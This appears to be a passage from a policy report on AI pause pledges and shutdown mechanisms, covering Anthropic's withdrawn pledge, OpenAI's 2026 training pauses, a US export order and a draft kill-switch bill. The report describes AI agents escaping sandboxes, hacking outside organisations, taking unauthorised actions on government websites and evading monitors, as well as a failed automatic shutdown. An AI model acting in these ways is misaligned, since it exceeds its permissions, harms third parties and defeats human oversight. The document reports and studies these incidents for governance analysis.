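| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave an oversight trust more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold again, limited who sees full risk reports |

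### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For instance, once AI can dramatically accelerate AI research, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work, search the logs with AI for suspicious behaviour, test its models' motives and pursue ambitious security research.

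Anthropic sets itself public goals in place of hard requirements and grades its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the argument is good enough. If they rely heavily on the claim that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve.

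The goals have led to some progress. Anthropic planned to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it did so on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic was already moderately confident of reaching this goal when it chose it, whereas the old promise was supposed to apply when the company could not do what safety required.

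Anthropic retained a conditional promise to delay. An appendix sets out three situations. It uses "highly capable" to mean a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | It no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
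| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until it matches or exceeds their safety | A single competitor without strong safeguards |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | It need not delay at all |

The first two situations leave a large gap. If Anthropic and one careless rival are about equally advanced, neither promise requires a delay, although this is when racing is most likely. Even when a promise does apply, it depends on what Anthropic knows about other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough.

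Readers also noticed that Anthropic had not said whether it could pause in other circumstances, and in April the company clarified that it could. The appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no promise applies. Anthropic has thus restored an intention, but nobody could show that it had failed to strongly consider a pause.

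The other changes in 2026 strengthened some checks on Anthropic and weakened others. The trust gained the power to demand an outside review and to veto the choice of reviewer. Staff lost some access. All staff with regular clearance could previously see the complete risk report, but Anthropic now has to show it to at least 200 employees. Anthropic reasonably feared leaks as it grew, but this is still a loss, because employees who know the full evidence are one of the few checks on a company that judges its own arguments.

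### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

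This argument claims that a lone pause does little good, which is plausible whenever rivals are close behind. It also makes the stronger claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe. That depends on the careful company being much more careful than the others and losing its influence quickly. Gan's model of two rival powers, in which a leader that stops alone also slows its follower for a while, gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

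Anthropic's second reason was that governments had done little. The company had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the highest safeguards would need government help anyway. The RAND Corporation had judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

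The third reason was that Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous too. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available.

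Holden Karnofsky, who had defended conditional pauses in 2023 and by then worked at Anthropic, led the rewriting. In his account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he took "significant responsibility" for the change and said he had pushed for it for about a year. He argued that the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. A company that must stop when it reports a dangerous ability has a reason to conclude that the ability is not there, and it can describe its risks more honestly if doing so doesn't force it to stop.

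I find no flaw in the logic of withdrawing such a promise openly if nobody should keep it alone.

An honest withdrawal lets the public know where it stands and keeps the company from breaking its word in a crisis. It also corrects any overconfidence in the safeguard, so it does some good even as it removes the safeguard. The defence of withdrawing is weaker on what should have followed. A company that believed only a common rule could work might have promised to pause whenever its main rivals agreed to, with a list naming them and an outside judge. The appendix comes closest to this, but it includes neither the list nor the judge.

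### The critics' case

Much of the anger came from people who had believed the policy was binding. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had always warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. But he conceded that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that "Anthropic is responsible for that." The mast is a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to one so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Economists use the story as shorthand for a commitment device. A forum commenter went further than Karnofsky and said that Anthropic's staff had themselves described the policy in those terms.

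The comment is one person's recollection and doesn't establish what the company told employees or investors. Together with Karnofsky's admission, though, it is fairly good evidence that some people trusted the promise more than its text justified. Some of them may have joined Anthropic, or defended it to sceptics, for that reason. This is the best evidence so far that a pause pledge gave false reassurance, but it doesn't show that anyone took fewer precautions as a result.

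In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the new version contained no hard commitments. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as a good argument. His criticism is slightly too sweeping, since the company did commit to publishing reports and submitting some of them to outside review. But these commitments only require a company to explain its decisions, and it can meet them all while continuing to train a model it considers dangerous.

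In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the change among actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's professed caution. His list, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei replied that the company had needed flexibility. He listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including support for California's AI safety law, strict biological filters and a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. He also said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

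Amodei's examples show that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. They do not rebut the criticism about the promise, because the company chose each sacrifice at the time, whereas a binding promise would have required sacrifices even when the company did not want to make them.

### The trigger arrives nine months later

Anthropic withdrew the promise when its models were getting close to one of its thresholds. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the first threshold for automated AI research. But it said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that the model's own goals posed little danger. A second, higher threshold, for dramatic acceleration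 of AI progress, required stronger security.

The redefined threshold in version 3.4 is close to that second one. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. A year at double speed would bring two normal years' growth, or an 81-fold increase.

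The July revision also required progress to be twice as fast as the fastest extended rate seen before AI contributed significantly. If AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of improvement run out, the threshold is not met. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect runaway acceleration. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The threshold, an acceleration by a factor of two, soon proved hard to apply. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration below that level. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards no. In a separate assessment in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was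 improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, released around the same time, had met the threshold, but said it was uncertain about this. It did not announce a pause, but said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more.

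The old policy might not have forced a pause, because it relied on tests of particular models, while Anthropic's finding rested on a forecast. The company had also never fully defined the higher safeguards, so it could have written a standard that it was able to meet. It says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the policy's spirit. If it had kept the ambitious safeguards it once had in mind, some of which it thought it might be unable to provide alone, a serious pause would have become hard to avoid. Anthropic withdrew the commitment only months before the trigger would have been reached, and after it had begun to see that coming.

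The November finding also bears on Anthropic's remaining promise. If Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model soon, it already meets one of the two conditions for the first situation in its appendix. The other condition is clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Because OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength, Anthropic can reasonably say it has no such evidence, so the promise does not bind it.

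### Pausing without a promise

Twenty days after that finding became public, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy did not require. Reports disagreed about what it had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a later release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026), which quotes TechCrunch, said Anthropic had postponed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model.

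A company that delays only a release can keep using the model internally, including to build the next one, whereas a delay in pre-training slows the development of frontier models. On either account, the delay was voluntary and short. Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, which leaves that judgement to him.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the six-week delay. Investors may have thought that caution would win customers or head off regulation, or been reacting to something else that day, but the delay evidently did not frighten them. OpenAI also paused training in 2026, once for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026).

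Companies can therefore pause without having promised to, at least while pausing sacrifices little. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of pledge to pause, but it would take effect only if people whose company depends on the belief that AI can be built safely gave up that belief. Amodei's more practical proposal is a law setting speed limits for every developer.

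### What a withdrawn pledge says about governments

Someone who doubts that officials would ever use an off switch could cite Anthropic. The company was founded out of concern for safety, had a written trigger for pausing, and had staff who took it seriously, but it gave up its promise before the trigger was met. If Anthropic would not hold itself to a promise to pause, a finance minister seems unlikely to do so.

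How much Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause suggests about a government's resolve depends on which of Anthropic's reasons the government would share. Competition at home would not be one of them, because a government can stop every company in its territory at once. Anthropic says it wants this, so in this respect its withdrawal is an argument for a public switch. But a government that halts alone still faces competition from abroad, which puts it in much the same position as Anthropic was. Bessent's argument about China is Kaplan's argument applied to countries. Anthropic's withdrawal therefore gives more reason to doubt that one country would halt alone than that rivals would halt under a verified agreement.

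Officials would face the same problem of unclear thresholds. They would probably know less about the company's models than the company does, and they would have to defend a figure like 1.97 against its lawyers. A government could reduce this problem by choosing a cruder trigger, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run, but it would then sometimes stop harmless work and miss dangerous work.

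Anthropic's complaint about government inaction is more direct evidence than its withdrawal about whether governments would act on a warning. Its policy was partly a test of whether a company's alarm would lead the government to act. The company raised its safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that a model would help people make weapons of mass destruction, but by its own account federal discussion of safety still made little progress. Officials had some excuse because the alarm was ambiguous, but the evidence for a halt would probably be ambiguous too.

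How easily a promise to pause can be abandoned also depends on its legal form. Anthropic's board could rewrite the company's promise after consulting the trust, and unlike Schelling's house buyer, the company forfeited only some goodwill. A legislature would have to repeal a binding statute in public, and opponents could delay the repeal. But if the statute only permits officials to use the off switch, they can choose not to use it without repealing anything.

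OpenAI's Charter may be a closer parallel to an unused government switch than Anthropic's promise, because no one could make OpenAI decide whether a rival had met the Charter's condition, and so it never had to announce anything. Anthropic had to announce that it was withdrawing its promise and explain why, and it was criticized for doing so.

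## Case reports from 2026: one government order and two company pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but frontier AI work still stopped three times in the next eight months, which counts against the claim that nobody ever stops. The US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer and work on its most capable models in September, both times without being ordered to.

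### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June the Trump administration issued an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

On 12 June the administration replaced its requests with an order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, its most advanced models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners on Anthropic's staff in the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users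 at such short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone the same day.

The government did not publish the letter or its reasons at the time. Press reports traced the order to an American company, which had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone who did so could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

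As its legal basis, the letter cited a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds stretched existing law. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or using one over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's power to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked it. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners everywhere. Legion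 LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said Fable would be available again worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

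The episode took 18 days, which left the courts little time to decide whether the order was lawful. This is a large advantage for officials who want to stop something briefly, but it would not help them with a halt of several years, because the courts would have time to rule.

### The dispute over motive

Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected the administration was targeting it again. The order also contrasted sharply with the administration's usual policy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced it would rescind the previous administration's AI export rule because the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

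Some evidence suggests that the concern was genuine and went beyond one company. That same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". On the day the order ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. But the request to OpenAI came before the model's release, while the order to Anthropic took models away from existing customers. The available facts fit a security scare, a grudge, or both.

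How much the case shows about officials' resolve depends on their motive. If they acted because they believed the models were dangerous, they were willing to disrupt a leading company within a day, on a warning and with no known victim. But if they acted partly because they disliked the company, the case is weaker evidence of how they would treat one they liked.

Even on the more favourable reading, this halt was unusually easy to order. It covered one company's models and did not forbid training, although for two weeks it kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from two of the models they worked on. Officials who refuse to slow AI development usually say that China would benefit. Here they feared that China and Russia would benefit from access to the models, so rivalry was a reason to order the halt. That reason would not apply to an order to stop training new models.

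The order also drew a reaction in Europe, where some lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. If other governments respond by building frontier models, a worldwide halt will have to cover more countries, so a state that uses its off switch alone can make an international one harder to build.

### OpenAI's first pause

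The Hugging Face break-in led to OpenAI's first pause, which mainly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The early dates below come from two Fortune articles, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) and *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and the later ones come from OpenAI's posts.

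| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 24 July | OpenAI promises a technical report, after a review overseen by a committee of its board |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, has "Critical" cyber capabilities |
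| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

Besides interrupting training, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters right after the break-in wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That expense can continue long after a two-week pause ends.

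The two-week pause was partial, though. It covered models intended for deployment, and smaller-scale work then continued under stricter rules. OpenAI told the public about the pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Customers kept every model they were using, so people outside the company gave up only earlier access to the next one.

Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI decided to slow the model's release because of its own test results, and announced this on 7 August, the day after reaching its conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called it possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

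### What the rules required at "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each kind of dangerous capability. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development because it could create a new route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

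A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is effectively a pledge to pause, and in 2026 OpenAI declared that one of its models had reached Critical.

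*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements. As of 18 August, a significant number of these were still paused, while some Astra training and testing continued.

OpenAI can defend this as consistent with the framework. On 7 August it had not concluded that Astra was Critical, only that it could not rule this out. More importantly, the instruction to stop applies only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, which it can do by writing a document, and it announced new safeguards on the same day. Other parts of the framework also require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which is a stricter test, but OpenAI judges whether its safeguards meet it. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders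 accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

A stricter reader could object that "halt" plainly means the company must stop first and write the standard afterwards, and that a model that might be Critical should be treated the same as one that is. The framework gives this view some support, since it says that models merely forecast to reach Critical should be "treated with extreme caution". Whichever reading is right, the pledge only slowed some work on the model. OpenAI's posts of August and 1 September do not mention the instruction to halt development.

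### A revision that had not appeared

OpenAI also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached Critical, the company wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. Constantin (2026) reported the plan the same day in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

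OpenAI is not known to have published a revised framework before it released Astra. When it declared the model Critical on 1 September, *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 framework. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include new guidelines for how its models should behave, but no new framework. OpenAI therefore seems to have developed and released its first Critical model under rules it had expected to replace beforehand.

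This does not prove that the safeguards were poor, and writing better protections first and a better policy later is defensible in an emergency. But it left outsiders with no settled policy to hold the company to. They could not tell whether the instruction to halt development would apply to the next Critical model, be softened, or be dropped.

The decision to release Astra depended heavily on OpenAI's own judgement. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for its predecessor. Another test tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. The predecessor did so 56% of the time when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release, but limited the most advanced cyber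 functions to a small group of testers.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when researchers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had named monitoring as one of its three main safeguards. It released the model anyway because other tests suggested that Astra was less likely to misbehave. An outside judge might have reached the same conclusion, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment.

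Astra reached its first customers 27 days after OpenAI said the model might be Critical. They were a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The trigger worked in that it slowed the company down and made it spend money on protection, but it served as a checkpoint on the way to release, far short of the open-ended halt that MIRI wants.

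### The shutdown that failed

On 20 September one of OpenAI's internal research models got limited access to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. It was trying to answer a research question and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.
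2. A member of staff acknowledged the alert three minutes later.
3. The automatic shutdown that should have followed did not happen.
4. The run went on for about another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) also reported the delay and noted that American lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches.

This was an unusually clear test of an off switch. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied to this alert, the run should have ended well within an hour, but it lasted nearly three. The failure happened even though OpenAI had spent the previous two months strengthening this part of its defences. The company also owned and controlled the machines, and no court or foreign government was preventing it from stopping the run.

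In the simple model of complacency, the weak step was the equipment, and the manual backup made up for it only after two and a half hours. The delay did no serious damage because the AI model did little with its access. A system that was copying itself to other machines could have done a great deal in that time, and a manual stop might have come too late.

The delay between the acknowledgement and the manual stop is consistent with more than one explanation. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had taken care of the problem, which would be a small example of a safeguard making someone less careful. But staff may also have been investigating the alert or struggling to work out which run it concerned.

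The incident is better evidence that people can overrate an off switch. On 1 September OpenAI told customers that its monitoring for Astra would automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity, and that this monitoring resembled the system it used internally. Nineteen days later the internal automatic shutdown failed. A customer who read the announcement would have had more confidence in such systems than their performance justified. But one failure is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and successful shutdowns do not get press coverage.

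### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, five days after the incident. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. The pause was wider than the first, covering training, evaluation and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. The company also abandoned training of the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment. Condon reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future.

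OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The pause had lasted between six and eleven days, since OpenAI linked it to an event on 20 September and announced it on 25 September. The restart covered both reinforcement learning and internal use, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed. OpenAI also barred frontier training from using the internet. Having agents attempt to escape is a reasonable way to test a repair, and more demanding than a review on paper. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it with its own models and decided that it had passed.

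The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone reassured by OpenAI's announcement of a pause was relying on outdated information. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems one day earlier, based on a review from earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

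OpenAI then improved the switch and the supervision. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, described as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". A week later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. These organisations arrived too late to judge either restart, but they could give the public an independent assessment of the next one.

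### Who stopped, for how long, and who decided when to resume

| | June order | First OpenAI pause | Second OpenAI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set it off | A reported way around safeguards | A break-in, then test results for Astra | A model reaching the internet |
| What stopped | Public access to two models | Some reinforcement learning, the largest planned run and some work on Astra | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
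| What continued | Other models and the companies' training | Products on sale and smaller-scale training | Products on sale |
| Length | 18 days | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Six to eleven days |
| Who judged the restart | Commerce Department | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| When the public learned of the stop | The same day | After the two-week pause had ended | Five days after the incident |
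| When the public learned of the restart | The same day | Four days after the large run restarted | 22 days after training restarted |
| Did rivals stop? | No, though OpenAI limited a release | None known | None known |

The June order was the only case in which the government, rather than the company, decided whether to lift the stop, and the government did not explain how it reached its decision. The terms of Lutnick's letter that reporters described were promises about future conduct and did not include a test showing that people could no longer get around the safeguards. A government that is independent of a company can therefore still lift a stop based on the company's assurances.

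The public learned least about OpenAI's restarts, the decisions that matter most to anyone relying on a pause. A company has good reason to announce a pause, since this shows that it takes an incident seriously. It gains less from announcing a restart, and in the second case an announcement would also have reminded people of the original failure.

No competitor is known to have joined either of OpenAI's pauses, although several had disclosed incidents, including Anthropic, which admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. By December OpenAI was saying that its pause had hurt it competitively. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company argued that common rules would let each developer slow down with a clearer idea of what its rivals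 had to do. The post did not specify the level at which a developer would have to stop or how it could earn permission to continue.

Rivals may also hesitate to pause together because they fear breaking antitrust law. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint pause can look like such an agreement even if its purpose is safety. A government order for every company to stop would remove this obstacle, so OpenAI's decision to pause alone is weak evidence about whether its competitors would have accepted a common rule.

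### How far short stops count as evidence for a long one

The three cases refute the strongest form of the credibility problem. People with a lot of money at stake stopped profitable or promising work, sometimes because of tests or warnings and before anyone had been harmed. Governments have mostly used standby powers after voters could see the damage, so the Astra slowdown is an encouraging exception. However, it followed the Hugging Face break-in so closely that the two are hard to separate.

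But a short stop needs far less resolve than a long one, and the cost-loss rule shows roughly how much less. In the earlier example, a halt that cost 200 and prevented damage of 1,000 required a 20% probability of disaster. Suppose a two-week pause costs 2, because the company can fix a fault and carry on, and the fix prevents the same damage. The pause is then worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%. A company that pauses for two weeks has shown only that it puts the risk above 0.2%. It might still refuse a long halt if it put the risk at 5% or even 15%.

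The real difference in cost could be even greater. A ten-year halt would last about 260 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause, and the burden of debts and idle data centres would hardly begin in the first month.

It is also easier to win an argument for pausing inside a company when everyone expects work to resume soon. OpenAI knew what had gone wrong in September, and it could repair the fault and test the repair. Nobody can say how long the halt that MIRI proposes would have to last, or exactly what would count as success. Officials would have to renew their decision every year without being able to say when the halt would achieve its aim.

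The stops also look rarer when compared with the incidents that did not lead to one. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In June an agent had got past restrictions on an Australian government website, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI discovered many of these incidents long afterwards, when it reviewed old records, so it had no chance to pause at the time. Even so, two pauses against that number of incidents suggest that companies stop training only after an unusually alarming or unusually public event.

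The government seems to have acted more forcefully where the danger was less severe. In June it forced models offline because someone had reported a way to misuse them. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and in September it emerged that they had taken unauthorised actions on federal websites. Yet the administration is not known to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything, and in the week of the September disclosure Trump ruled out putting brakes on AI.

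There are two reasonable explanations. Export controls suit concerns about foreign users much better than concerns about the model itself, and by September OpenAI had already stopped on its own. But the second explanation is also worrying, because the pause gave officials a milder alternative to acting themselves, as the UBS merger did. OpenAI ended its pause after a few days, on its own judgement, and the government would have learned about the restart three weeks late if it had relied on public announcements.

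The best reason to be encouraged by short stops is that they provide practice, which seems to have made American regulators readier to close failing banks. A company learns from each pause which work it can interrupt safely, how long a restart takes and which parts of the shutdown system fail. OpenAI would probably not have learned about its broken automatic shutdown from a written plan. Pauses may also reassure managers that stopping for a week does not ruin the business. This would make a stop of perhaps several months more likely. It would do less for a halt of many years, which is hard because losses mount, rivals must stop too and there is no restart date. Short pauses give no practice at handling those problems.

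## Draft laws and proposals: who would act, and when

When OpenAI stopped training in September 2026, no law required it to, and no official was responsible for deciding when it could restart. Several proposals would change that, but none had become law by early December. They differ most on what must happen before anyone may act.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown through the department's cybersecurity agency. It covers companies that sell access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, calls that revenue threshold "very, very high" in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* and expects few companies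 to meet it. A laboratory that trained powerful models but sold nothing would not be covered, though the agency could revise the definitions each year.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary could order a company to act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following:

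- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

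Only one of these requires a victim, so the bill depends less on visible harm than most past uses of standby powers did. But the incident must already have occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or tempting a system on purpose to find its faults. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because companies would test less if any alarming result could lead to a shutdown.

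It could also exclude the kind of event that made the bill newsworthy. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in happened "during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, so the company could have argued that the break-in did not count. The department could have replied that another company's servers are not a controlled environment, which the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face reported the break-in, so the drafters probably did not have that case in mind.

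If an incident has occurred, the Secretary "may", but need not, order proportionate action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Congress receives a report only if the Secretary issues an order, so a decision to do nothing might leave no public record.

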